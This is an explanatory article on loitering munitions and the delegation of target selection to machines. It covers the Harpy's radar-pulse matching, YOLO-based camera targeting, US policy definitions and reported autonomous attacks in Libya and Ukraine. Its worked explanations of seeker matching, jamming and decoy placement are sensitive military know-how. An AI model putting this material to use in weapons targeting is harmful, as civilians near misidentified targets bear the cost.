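# Loitering Munitions and the Delegation of Target Selection to Machines

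## What does it mean to give a weapon a class of targets rather than a target?

A loitering munition is an uncrewed, expendable aircraft with a built-in warhead. It can wait over an area and search for a target, and it destroys itself when it strikes. It combines features of the guided missile and the armed drone. A missile normally flies straight to a target that somebody found before launch. A reusable drone can circle and search for hours, but it attacks by dropping a bomb or firing a missile, then returns to base.

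Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 models of loitering munition that at least 16 states had acquired. They wrote in a companion post that nearly 24 states were producing them by mid-2022, up from fewer than ten in 2017. The models built for use against people can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours.

Loitering munitions are a loosely defined category. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, counts the anti-ship Tomahawk missile of the early 1980s among the weapons that people call loitering. He writes that the missile flew to the estimated position of an enemy ship and, if it found nothing there, began a radar search of all the water the ship could have reached since the missile's launch.

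The same aircraft can be ordered to hit a specific radar, or to hit any radar of a certain type that appears in a particular valley before four o'clock. The category in the second order is the target class, and a particular object that belongs, or seems to belong, to that class is an instance. In target-class autonomy, people choose the class and the machine chooses the instance. The usual example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that hunts radars.

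### Who does what in an attack

Soldiers call the sequence of steps in an attack a "kill chain". In the six-step version used here, a person or machine must search an area, detect an object, identify it, select it as the target, strike it, and assess the result. The table shows who or what performs each step under three arrangements.

| Step | Manual steering | Terminal guidance | Target-class autonomy |
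|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Operator, through the munition's camera | Operator, through the munition's camera | Munition, within an area that people set |
| Detect | Operator | Operator, sometimes with prompts from software | Munition |
| Identify | Operator | Operator, sometimes with prompts from software | Munition |
| Select | Operator | Operator | Munition |
| Strike | Operator steers to impact | Munition steers onto the object that the operator marked | Munition |
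| Assess | People, using another sensor | People, using another sensor | People, if another sensor happens to be watching |

Manual steering and terminal guidance differ mainly in how the munition is steered during the strike. In both, a person chooses the target. Under terminal guidance, the munition then steers itself onto that target, though it can still miss or lose its lock. Under target-class autonomy, a person specifies a class of targets and the machine selects which object in that class to strike. An onlooker might not be able to tell this from terminal guidance, since the munition flies the last stretch alone in both cases.

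Makers present most current loitering munitions as belonging in the first two columns. According to Bode and Watts, they advertise an operator who watches through a two-way data link, must authorise the strike and can call it off. The pressure to go further comes largely from the link, which jamming, hills, distance and the curve of the earth can all cut. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls this link the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share. A munition that selects its own target from a class does not need the link.

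### The mandate and the target profile

A weapon with target-class autonomy still operates within limits that people set before the search. These limits, which together form the mandate, are the class of target, the area, the time and the number of attacks. The number of attacks is simple to limit for loitering munitions, because each one can strike only once.

Work gives the example of the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which the United States developed after the 1991 Gulf War to find mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and destroy any object there whose signature matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they judged the risk of unintended attacks too high, especially with a larger area or a longer search.

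The Pentagon did field the CBU-105, a guided dispenser that releases 40 small warheads over a group of vehicles. Each warhead finds its own vehicle, so machines choose the individual targets here too. But a person first chooses the group, and the dispenser covers an area of roughly 1,500 by 500 feet. The abandoned system's search area was more than two thousand times as large. People can therefore delegate the choice of individual targets to different degrees, and how much they delegate depends a good deal on the size of the area the weapon may search.

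The weapon detects targets and steers toward them with a seeker, which consists of a sensor and a processor. The seeker has only signals to work on, so engineers must also translate a class such as "air-defence radars" or "armoured vehicles" into a target profile, a sensor pattern that the weapon treats as a sign that an object belongs to the class. For a radar, the profile might consist of the frequency, length and spacing of its radio pulses. For a tank, it might be a heat pattern or an outline in a camera image.

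A class and its profile never match perfectly. A radar that has stopped transmitting still belongs to its class, but it no longer matches a profile based on radio pulses. A false target, an object outside the class that the weapon may mistake for a member, can match the profile very well. The mismatch is probably worst for human beings. A camera can pick out a human figure, but whether the person is a combatant depends on status and conduct, and an outline is poor evidence of either. Bode and Watts found that 14 of the 24 munitions they studied had target profiles for attacking people, though this does not mean that those 14 select their victims without an operator.

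### One radar, attacked three ways

Suppose that an army wants to destroy a truck-mounted air-defence radar. A listening post picked up its transmissions from a valley in the morning, but the truck moves every few hours and nobody has seen it since. At two in the afternoon a commander launches a loitering munition. At that moment the commander knows:

- the type of radar to attack;
- the edges of the search area, a box ten kilometres on a side;
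- the time limit, two hours;
- the largest possible number of strikes, which is one;
- that a radar of this type was transmitting from somewhere in the box that morning.

The commander does not know whether the radar is still there or whether there is now a second one. No one knows exactly when or where the munition will come down, or who will be nearby.

This list is the same under all three arrangements. A loitering munition can take off before anyone has found a target, no matter who or what will choose it. The arrangements differ in how much a person learns between launch and impact.

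An operator steering a munition manually spots a truck with a raised antenna behind a farmhouse after forty minutes. There are people in the yard, so the operator circles until the truck drives off, checks it again and flies the munition into it. With terminal guidance, the operator sees and weighs the same things, then marks the truck on the screen, and the munition steers itself into it. If somebody steps into the road, the operator can still break off the attack as long as the link holds.

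With target-class autonomy, the munition dives when its receiver picks up pulses that match the profile. The farmhouse does not affect this, because the profile contains nothing about farmhouses. The commander's list has no more entries at impact than it had at two o'clock.

A second radar of the same type might be parked beside a clinic. The mandate covers both radars, and the munition may strike whichever one it matches first. If it strikes the one by the clinic, it has worked correctly, because it has hit a real member of its class in the right area and at the right time. A better seeker would not prevent this mistake, which is different from hitting a false target, such as a weather radar with similar pulses.

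The International Committee of the Red Cross based its 2021 position on autonomous weapons on the user's limited knowledge of the eventual strike. In its account, the user launches the weapon without choosing, or even knowing, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. The weapon then applies force when something in its surroundings matches a generalised target profile.

The missing facts matter because three basic rules of the law of war depend on them:

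- **Distinction:** attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** attackers must not launch a strike if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precaution:** attackers must do what is feasible to verify targets and to avoid or reduce civilian harm, and must call off a strike that turns out to be unlawful.

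### The American definitions

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), is the best-known official attempt to distinguish these arrangements. The Department calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". ("Engage" is the military word for attack.) A semi-autonomous system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected.

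A new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), kept both definitions nearly word for word but shortened "human operator" to "operator". More importantly, it added a glossary entry that limits "specific target group" to a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, and excludes "a general class of targets or a specific type of target". Under the 2012 wording, somebody could have argued that all the radars of one type in a valley formed a specific target group, which the operator had selected by naming it. The 2023 wording rules out that argument, so a weapon that selects its own target from a class is autonomous, however narrow the class.

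A weapon with terminal guidance can still count as semi-autonomous, since both versions of the directive list that guidance among the functions a semi-autonomous weapon may perform. The directive seems not to cover munitions that an operator steers by hand, because the Department exempts them.

The two definitions can overlap, though, because one depends on what a weapon *can* do and the other on what its users *intend* it to do. A munition that can switch between operator approval and self-selection always meets the first definition, and it arguably also meets the second when set to operator approval. The 2023 directive deals with this overlap in its approval rules, where the Department counts weapons with both modes as autonomous.

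A missile that locks on to a target only after launch is harder to classify. The Department calls it semi-autonomous if its users rely on tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends on what people know about the ground. The same missile could be semi-autonomous over a desert that is empty except for one known radar, and autonomous over the valley in the example.

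Work offers a simpler test based on the order of events. A person chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon chooses its own target after a person activates it. This test works for loitering munitions only if "activate" means committing the munition to an attack. If it meant launch, the test would wrongly count a munition as autonomous even when an operator launched it to look around and later steered it by hand.

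The definitions may soon change, because on June 5, 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. In July, Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* still gave January 2023 as the date of the last revision. The deadline passed on September 3, and it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued a new text since then.

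### Why people dispute the word "autonomous"

Nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, complained Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Part of the trouble is that the word has at least two ordinary senses. In the directive's sense it concerns only who selects the target, and a very simple machine can qualify. Work includes the CAPTOR, a torpedo that the US Navy began anchoring to the sea floor in 1979, which released itself when its sonar matched the sound of a hostile submarine. (The directive itself does not apply to mines, so even this example is untidy.)

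In the other sense, which CSIS describes, an autonomous machine receives a goal and works out its own route, target and method of attack. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy of this kind, yet in the next sentence they call the Russian V2U drone "fully autonomous". Readers who define the word differently can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether autonomous weapons exist.

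Some writers reserve "automated" for the simpler machines, a distinction Bode and Watts call politically contested. If states ban or restrict "autonomous" weapons, the label will determine which existing weapons the rules cover. Manufacturers also have commercial reasons to stretch the label, since advertising autonomy helps sell weapons and saying that an operator is in charge reassures people. The phrase "human in the loop" does not settle the matter either. US policy does not require one, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained this before the directive was revised in 2023, and the phrase appears in neither version.

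The newest dispute is over what counts as part of the weapon. In their CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to widen the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system to cover any software that selects targets and directs force, as well as the munitions that carry out the strike. Under that definition, a loitering munition that cannot choose targets could still be part of such a system if a program at headquarters picked a radar and sent the munition to strike it without human approval.

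## How does a munition that hunts radars choose which one to attack?

Air forces began to want a munition that finds radars on its own because radar crews had learned to switch their radars off. Anti-radiation weapons home on a radar's radio emissions. When these stop, an ordinary anti-radiation missile has nothing to steer by, and it cannot stay in the air until the crew transmits again. North Vietnamese crews defeated American missiles this way, according to the National Museum of the USAF's *Northrop AGM-136A Tacit Rainbow*.

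Radar crews who switched off their sets put the attacking aircraft at risk even when no missile was wasted. Air Power Australia's *Rockwell AGM-130A/B and Northrop AGM-136A Tacit Rainbow*, written while Tacit Rainbow was still in trials, reports that crews usually went silent while specialist radar-hunting aircraft were overhead, then switched back on once those aircraft had left. To keep the radars off, the aircraft had to keep circling within reach of guns and short-range missiles.

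Tacit Rainbow was an American attempt to suppress radars with expendable missiles. Bombers and fighters would release swarms of these small jet-powered missiles ahead of the main attack. Each missile would fly to a set area, search for radars on a preprogrammed list and dive on one that was transmitting. If the radar shut down, the missile would keep patrolling until its fuel ran out. It could protect the bombers without hitting anything, because a radar that stays off cannot direct fire at them.

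The missile never entered service. Northrop was supposed to finish developing it by July 1983, but the Air Force did not clearly define what it needed until 1985, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Acquisition of the Tacit Rainbow Anti-Radiation Missile System* (1991). The auditors put the programme's estimated total cost at about $4 billion. GAO, Congress's audit office, found the missile unreliable in tests, and its *Electronic Warfare* (1991) dates the cancellation to December 1990. The museum dates it to 1991 and gives budget reasons. The recorded objections concern money, management and reliability, not the fear of unintended attacks that later helped to stop the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System.

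Israel built the Harpy on its experience in Lebanon in 1982, when it used anti-radiation missiles and decoy drones very successfully against air defences, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Germany, Britain and the United States started similar projects in the early 1990s but cancelled them, which left Israel with most of the export market. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) still makes and sells the Harpy, which it calls a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" in its brochure *HARPY* (2025). IAI advertises on its website that users can launch the munition without knowing where the target is.

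### One flight of a Harpy

Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, an undated trade article, describes a Harpy mission from the truck to the target. Soldiers at a ground control station plan the mission and program each munition separately. Shortly before launch, they test each munition's seeker against a radar simulator. A rocket then pushes the 135-kilogram aircraft out of its canister, and the aircraft follows waypoints to its patrol area, where it can stay for several hours.

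Once the Harpy is over the area, its seeker searches for radar signals along the flight track and to the sides. When it picks one up, the onboard computer compares the signal with a library of hostile emitters and ranks it as a threat. If the signal matches, the Harpy dives almost vertically and steers down the beam. The warhead explodes just above the radar to do the most damage to the antenna and the facilities around it.

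If its target radar shuts down during the attack, the Harpy can break off and resume circling. If no radar transmits, it flies to a designated place and destroys itself. SIPRI reports that the newer Harpy NG can carry several preprogrammed scenarios, so that it moves on to secondary targets if it cannot find the preferred ones.

A battery of three trucks carries 54 Harpys and can launch them all together, so a commander who wants to limit the number of attacks has to launch fewer of them.

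### How the matching works

IAI does not publish the Harpy's matching rules, but the general method is well known because warships and aircraft use it to identify nearby radars.

Most radars send out short pulses of radio waves and listen for echoes in the gaps. Four features of these pulses help to tell one type of radar from another:

- **Carrier frequency** is the frequency of the radio wave itself, usually given in megahertz (MHz).
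- **Pulse width** is how long each pulse lasts, often around a microsecond (a millionth of a second).
- **Pulse repetition interval** is the time from the start of one pulse to the start of the next. A long-range radar needs a long interval, because an echo should return before the next pulse leaves. An interval of 1,000 microseconds allows for echoes from up to 150 kilometres away.
- **Scan pattern** is the way the radar sweeps its beam. Received strength changes with the direction in which the radar points, as *A New Radar Signal Multiparameter-Based Deinterleaving Method* (2022) explains. A distant receiver therefore picks up a rotating radar as a cluster of strong pulses each time the beam comes round.

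A receiver normally records each pulse's arrival time, frequency, width, angle of arrival and strength (Agnihotri and Kaur, 2026, *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings*). It has to work out a radar's pulse repetition interval and scan pattern from many pulses, and it can do that only after sorting out which pulses came from the same radar.

Suppose two radars are transmitting and pulses arrive at 0, 300, 980, 1,340, 1,960, 2,380, 2,940 and 3,420 microseconds. The gaps between neighbouring pulses are irregular (300, 680, 360, 620, 420, 560 and 480), but the gap from each pulse to the one two places later alternates between 980 and 1,040. So the pulses form two regular trains, with intervals of 980 and 1,040 microseconds. Older sorting programs do this on a larger scale. They count how often each time difference occurs and treat the most frequent ones as likely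 intervals.

The method fails when pulses go missing or when radars deliberately vary their intervals, as many modern ones do. Frequency and angle help, since pulses that arrive from the same direction at the same frequency probably come from the same radar. Sorting is still hard in crowded conditions. Agnihotri and Kaur trained a neural network to sort pulses and tested it on a public set of simulated signals, with an average of about nine radars active in each stretch of 256 pulses. Their best version scored 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This result covers one research method on simulated data and doesn't measure the performance of any fielded seeker, though there is no obvious reason to expect much better from a small expendable aircraft.

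The angle of arrival also lets the munition steer. One common technique uses two antennas a short distance apart. Unless the radar is straight ahead, each wave reaches one antenna slightly before the other, and this produces a phase difference between the two signals:

phase difference = 360° × (spacing ÷ wavelength) × sin(angle)

If the antennas are half a wavelength apart and the signals they receive differ in phase by 30 degrees, the sine of the angle is one sixth, so the radar lies about 9.6 degrees off the munition's nose. The munition turns until the phase difference is zero and keeps it there. Because it steers by the radar's signal, it can hit a radar whose coordinates nobody knew, but it loses its guidance when the radar stops transmitting.

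### Two radars inside one library entry

An emitter library lists radar types and the signal values each is known to use. Intelligence services build these libraries by recording foreign radars and analysing the signals. The paper *The E-Intelligence System* (2022) describes how analysts turn the results into databases for the electronic-warfare equipment of individual weapon systems.

 The contents are secret, so outsiders cannot check how broad the entries are.

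The ranges cannot be very narrow, because a modern radar changes its values during normal operation. The table shows an invented entry for an air-defence radar and two radars that a munition might find in the same coastal area. One is the intended target and the other directs shipping in a harbour.

| Feature | Library entry | Air-defence radar | Harbour radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier frequency (MHz) | 9,350–9,450 | 9,385 | 9,410 |
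| Pulse width (microseconds) | 0.7–1.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Pulse repetition interval (microseconds) | 900–1,100 | 980 | 1,040 |
| Time between sweeps of the beam (seconds) | 2.0–3.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Both radars match every line of the library entry. The receiver has measured them correctly and can detect that there are two, but nothing in the library excludes the harbour radar.

Such overlap is common. *WVEmbs with its Masking* (2025), a paper on sorting radar signals, uses a dataset of twelve radars. One transmits at 9,610 to 9,620 MHz with pulses of 8 to 10 microseconds, and another at 9,606 to 9,612 MHz with pulses of 9 to 10 microseconds. The second radar's repetition intervals, 37 to 63 microseconds, fall within the first one's range of 37 to 148.

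Narrowing an entry reduces false targets but makes the munition miss more of the radars it is meant to attack. For example, shrinking the invented entry to 9,375–9,395 MHz would exclude the harbour radar. But if the air-defence radar hops evenly across the original entry's 100 MHz, only a fifth of its pulses would match the narrower entry, and the munition might circle above the radar without attacking.

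If both radars match, the munition uses its ranking to choose between them. Suppose it ranks the strongest signal first, both radars transmit with equal power, and the harbour radar is 5 kilometres away while the air-defence radar is 15 kilometres away. Signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so the harbour radar's pulses arrive nine times as strong and the munition dives on that radar.

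An air-defence crew that fears an attack switches off its radar, which is the tactic loitering munitions were meant to defeat. This makes the problem worse, because the harbour staff have no reason to switch off their radar, and it may soon be the only matching radar still transmitting.

Small manufacturing differences between transmitters leave a faint "fingerprint" on each pulse, which could in principle help a munition identify a particular radar. In *BladeSEI*, White, Jones and colleagues (2026) recorded twelve transmitters of the same model and trained software to tell them apart. With a strong signal, the best program scored above 0.98 out of 1. With a weaker signal, its scores fell to 0.71 for one kind of pulse and 0.57 for another, and when the signal was no stronger than the noise, it did little better than guessing. These tests took place in a shielded chamber, with training and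 test pulses from the same session. A munition would also need an earlier recording of its target radar, which an army may well not have if the radar has just arrived at the front.

### What the pulses leave out

Even a perfect match identifies only the type of radar, not its owner. Two armies at war may have bought the same model, a neutral neighbour may operate it across the border, or one side may have captured a set from the other. Planners can draw the search area to exclude friendly and neutral radars, but only those they know about.

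The pulses also carry no information about the radar's surroundings. SIPRI found that the target-recognition systems then in service could not detect civilians or civilian objects near a target, so they could not make the judgements that proportionality and precaution require. They applied the rule of distinction only crudely, by ignoring everything that did not match a stored signature.

A Harpy also cannot detect surrender. The law protects soldiers who have given up, but if a crew walks out with raised hands and leaves the radar running, the signal stays the same. SIPRI knew of only one machine that could recognise a gesture of surrender, a South Korean sentry gun that was already out of service. A radar crew can affect a Harpy only by stopping transmission, and the munition then waits.

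### The Harop and other relatives

The Harop, which IAI first displayed in 2009, adds a camera and a two-way data link. Watts and Bode (2023) quote IAI's account of how it works in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*. The munition flies by itself to a holding area. An operator then directs it to the target area, selects a target on the video and orders the attack, and can still call it off. The Harop can therefore attack things that emit no radar signals, such as a truck or a gun.

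It is less clear whether the Harop can also attack radars without an operator. SIPRI says it has a fully autonomous mode, apparently reserved for attacks on air defences, and several analysts cited by Watts and Bode agree. But Watts and Bode themselves list only cameras among its sensors, and IAI markets it as a weapon with a person in control. The sources may be describing different versions, or some may have assumed that the Harpy's successor, sometimes called the Harpy 2, has the same abilities.

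IAI has since put both kinds of sensor, a camera and a radar-homing seeker, into one 50-kilogram munition, which it offers both as "fully autonomous" and with a "man in the loop" (*MINI HARPY*, 2025). Watts and Bode report that the radar receiver can point the camera at a transmitter so that an operator can look before approving the strike. In its brochure, IAI says it includes a person "to avoid collateral damage", which the radar receiver cannot do alone.

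China bought the original Harpy. According to Defense Update, IAI's work on upgrading the Chinese munitions caused a serious quarrel between Israel and the United States in 2005, because the Pentagon accused Israel of breaking its agreements by doing that work.

Taiwan's version is the Chien Hsiang, with a reported range of 1,000 kilometres and an endurance of five hours. Observers call it a near-copy of the Harpy, but officials at the state institute that makes it say the likeness is coincidental. Taiwan planned to build 104. The Chien Hsiang has a camera as well as a radar seeker, and it can reportedly abandon a dive and go back to circling if the radar switches off. Watts and Bode write only that it could "possibly" attack without direct human supervision.

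### Which ones have fought, and who chose the targets

The Harop's combat use is the best documented. In April 2016 Azerbaijan used it to hit six Armenian military targets in Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory the two countries disputed. The targets included artillery, air-defence systems, a runway and a bus full of volunteers. An Armenian spokesman said seven people died on the bus. According to SIPRI, Azerbaijani operators reportedly kept control of the attacks. The choice of targets supports this, because a bus does not transmit radar pulses, so a radar-homing seeker could not have found it.

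Azerbaijan used Harops again in the 2020 war. Armada International's *Weapons That Watch and Wait* reports that they destroyed Armenian air defences and then attacked other heavy equipment, including tanks. The attacks on tanks must have relied on the camera. It is unclear from public accounts whether an operator picked each radar.

There seems to be no well-documented case of a Harpy finding and striking a radar in war by itself. IAI's brochure advertises "unmatched mission success in combat" but doesn't name a battle. Bode and Watts note that the Harpy is widely considered an autonomous weapon, but that it remains unclear whether any army has fielded it in an autonomous mode. Some reports cite the Harop's victories, such as Azerbaijan's in 2016, as proof of what the Harpy can do, but this confuses two weapons, because the Harop's victories relied on human operators using cameras.

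### Are radars a safe class to delegate?

Many people have found the Harpy less troubling than other autonomous weapons because it attacks radars. Armada International remarks that the autonomy of loitering munitions "didn't matter much" when they mainly attacked air-defence radars.

A serious argument behind this is that an air-defence radar is a military object by its nature, so an attacker does not have to work out what somebody is using it for, as it would with a truck or a house. The radar also transmits a signal unlike anything most objects in a landscape give off. And unlike a person whom a camera has mistaken for a soldier, its crew can stop an attack by switching the radar off, which still gives the attacker what it wanted.

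Bode and Watts accept part of the argument. They want states to limit weapons of this kind to objects that are military by nature, and to ban them from targeting people. But they also want to keep these weapons out of populated areas, and the argument seems to need that condition too, because a radar is still a military object when it stands beside a clinic. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) raises the same problem for land targets in general, since it is uncertain when and where a munition will strike, and there is a large number and variety of civilians and objects on the ground.

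Another flaw in the argument is that a radar can match the munition's target profile without belonging to the class it is meant to attack. The harbour radar in the example is not an air-defence radar, but it emits pulses that match the profile. Some radars have both civilian and military uses, such as an air-traffic radar that also supplies data to an air force. Faster anti-radiation missiles, which home on the same kind of signal, have already struck friendly and civilian sites.

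An enemy can exploit the gap too. White and colleagues point out that one software-controlled transmitter could imitate several radars at once. A defender might put such a device in an empty field as a decoy, which would only waste munitions. A less scrupulous defender might put it near a hospital, where it could draw an attack.

SIPRI explains that crude target recognition has often been tolerable because armies intend it to help operators, in places where civilians are unlikely to be. The Harpy is not an aid to an operator, but it can be used where civilians are unlikely to be, such as over a desert or a well-mapped front line. The case for treating radars as a safe class of target is fairly strong there. It mostly fails over a coastal city, even though the radar, the library and the seeker could be the same.

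The longer the anti-ship Tomahawk flew, the larger the area of open sea it had to search by radar. A missile flying at 500 miles an hour takes half an hour to cover 250 miles. In that time a ship moving at 30 miles an hour can travel 15 miles in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square miles, which might also contain merchant ships and fishing boats. The Harpy's receiver starts from a signal typical of certain radars, but a search radar gets an echo from any large ship, and the echo doesn't show which country the ship belongs to.

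Norway's Naval Strike Missile, a later design, instead compares a ship's infrared image with stored models to determine its class, SIPRI reports.

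## Have camera-guided munitions chosen their own targets in war?

A munition that recognises targets with a camera can attack people and vehicles as well as radars. Since 2021, several reports have described such munitions choosing their own targets in combat. At least one report is probably right, but the strength of the evidence varies widely, and the machines often had a smaller role in choosing targets than the headlines suggest.

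### From labelled photographs to a target

Most of these weapons seem to rely on a detection network, a program that takes in a camera frame and outputs labelled boxes around the objects it detects. To build one, people collect thousands of images, draw a box around every object of interest and label it with a class. Training software then compares the network's boxes with the human ones and adjusts millions of internal numbers until the two mostly agree. Where photographs are scarce, developers can generate artificial ones. Scaleout, a Swedish company that makes software for drones, is working on this with AI Verse, according to Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*.

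YOLO, a popular family of detection networks, is short for "You Only Look Once" because the networks process the whole frame in a single pass. This makes them fast enough for a small aircraft. Scaleout uses YOLO networks, and the V2U, a Russian drone that can work without an operator, reportedly runs a version called YOLOv5 (CSIS, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*).

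Given a frame of 640 by 640 pixels, YOLOv5 evaluates 25,200 candidate boxes. For each box it produces one score for the presence of any object at all and a further score for every class on its list. The software multiplies them:

confidence = object score × class score

It then discards every box whose confidence falls below a threshold people set in advance, and removes duplicates where boxes overlap. In an invented example, the mandate names armoured vehicles, the threshold is 0.75 and three objects are in view.

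| Object on the ground | Best label | Object score | Class score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank behind a hedge | Armoured vehicle | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Tracked excavator in the open | Armoured vehicle | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Lorry in the open | Truck | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The munition rejects the truck because trucks are outside its mandate, and the tank because its confidence score is too low. It attacks the excavator. With a threshold of 0.65, the tank would also qualify, but a munition that ranks targets by confidence would still attack the excavator. With a threshold of 0.85, the munition would attack nothing.

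The network can only assign labels from a fixed list of classes. The public version of YOLOv5 has 80 everyday classes, including person, car and truck, but none for tanks, so an army that wants to use it to target tanks has to retrain it. A network may label an excavator as an armoured vehicle partly because its list has no better label.

An engineer can read a radar-hunting munition's emitter library and see whether a harbour radar, for example, matches an entry. A detection network's target profile is spread over millions of numbers, so the only practical way to learn what fits it is to run pictures through the network. Someone who recovers the computer from a wreck may be able to read the list of object classes, but would have to run such tests to find out what the network assigns to each class.

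Even the target classes are uncertain for the V2U. CSIS writes that the drone recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". This is hard to reconcile with YOLOv5, which outputs boxes with class labels. The difference matters because a drone that dives on anything that stands out from its background barely has a target class.

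The network runs on a computer inside the aircraft. The model repeatedly found in wrecks is Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a civilian module for robots and machine vision that costs a few hundred dollars. If the camera delivers 30 frames a second, the module has about 33 milliseconds to process each one. Scaleout says in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity* that armies can easily buy the computing power but supplying the energy is harder, because the processor competes with the motors, sensors and radio for power.

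The camera also limits the distance at which a munition can recognise a target. In an image 640 pixels wide with a 60-degree view, a seven-metre vehicle is about 4 pixels long at one kilometre and 19 at 200 metres. Neither a network nor a person can identify much from 4 pixels. Sharper cameras and zoom lenses extend the distance, but a cheap drone can recognise a target only late in its flight.

### Finding the search area without satellites

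Both sides in Ukraine jam satellite navigation, so the munition needs another way to reach its search area. It can estimate its position from its speed, heading and flight time, but the errors add up. An error of one metre per second in the wind estimate becomes a position error of 1.2 kilometres after twenty minutes.

An aircraft's computer can correct for drift by comparing the ground below with terrain images that people loaded before launch. It finds the best match and works out how far the aircraft has drifted. CSIS describes a related method in the V2U, which carries a laser altimeter and follows the profile of the terrain at low altitude.

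Navigation errors also weaken the mandate. People may draw a search area that leaves out a village, but this only protects the village if the munition can determine its own position. A munition that is 1.2 kilometres off course will search the wrong area, even if it otherwise works normally.

### Why jamming favours machine selection

Under terminal guidance, an operator has to see the target on the video and mark it. The link must therefore last until the target is large enough to recognise, which may not happen until the last few hundred metres, where jamming is often worst. If the operator's transmitter is 15 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is beside the target, 500 metres from the drone, the jammer's signal arrives 900 times as strong as the operator's.

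The Molniya is a cheap Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood. According to CSIS, an operator marks the target, and on the final approach software follows a high-contrast moving shape in the camera image, steering toward it even if the link to the operator fails. The software does not classify objects, so it couldn't tell a tank from a bus. It doesn't need to, because a person has already identified the target.

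Jamming achieves very little once the operator has marked the target, so defenders have good reason to jam earlier and from further out, before the operator can mark anything. Attackers can avoid the jamming by controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable that unreels behind it, but the cable adds weight, reduces the explosive load and shortens the flight. They can also send the drone to a stored position, which can work against a building but not against a truck that has moved. The remaining option is to let the machine find and mark the target itself.

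V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile-phone network, CSIS reports. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or any other means of outside communication, so defenders had no signal to jam and the side that launched the drones could not call off a strike.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Each reported case can be assessed by asking what people fixed beforehand, what the machine chose, who says so, and on what evidence. For the oldest case, the answers to all four questions are poor.

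The Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter made by STM, attacks by diving onto its target. In March 2020, troops of Libya's UN-backed Government of National Accord launched an offensive near Tripoli against Khalifa Haftar's forces. A year later, a UN panel of experts reported that supply convoys and retreating fighters had come under attack from armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and from other loitering munitions. The panel wrote that these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity". *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case for lawyers, reprints the passage with James Vincent's 2021 analysis from The Verge.

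The "or" in the panel's wording leaves open the possibility that the Kargu-2 did little or none of the hunting. Vincent pointed out that a weapon can be programmed to attack without a link and never do so. The panel also did not specify a target class or search area, so readers cannot tell which decisions people had made and which they had left to the machine.

The panel did not attribute any deaths to a Kargu-2, although news stories suggested that autonomous drones had hunted down people. Its next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", a phrase Vincent applied to Haftar's forces. But the phrase seems to refer to losses of their Pantsir air-defence systems, because the panel wrote in the same sentence that the losses continued even when crews used the systems passively, with cameras instead of radar. The offensive also involved howitzers and rockets, which makes it even harder to trace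 any death to one weapon.

Experts disagreed about how to read the passage. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought the panel had "heavily" implied that the Kargu-2 used machine learning to pick targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the drone could pick targets that way, but said nobody knew whether it had.

STM advertised its drone as having onboard machine-learning algorithms that could respond to stationary or moving targets, including people. After the UN report drew attention, the company's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had a commercial reason to make the first claim and a reputational reason to make the second, so neither is strong evidence of what the drone can do.

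Better photographs of the wrecks might not have shown whether the munitions had flown autonomously. Kallenborn observed that a Kargu-2 looks the same under autonomous or manual control, because the difference is in the programming.

### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

New Scientist gave a more direct account on June 10, 2026, reporting that Ukraine had tried out drones set to destroy anything in a given area, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The magazine's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, who spoke at a Ukrainian embassy press event.

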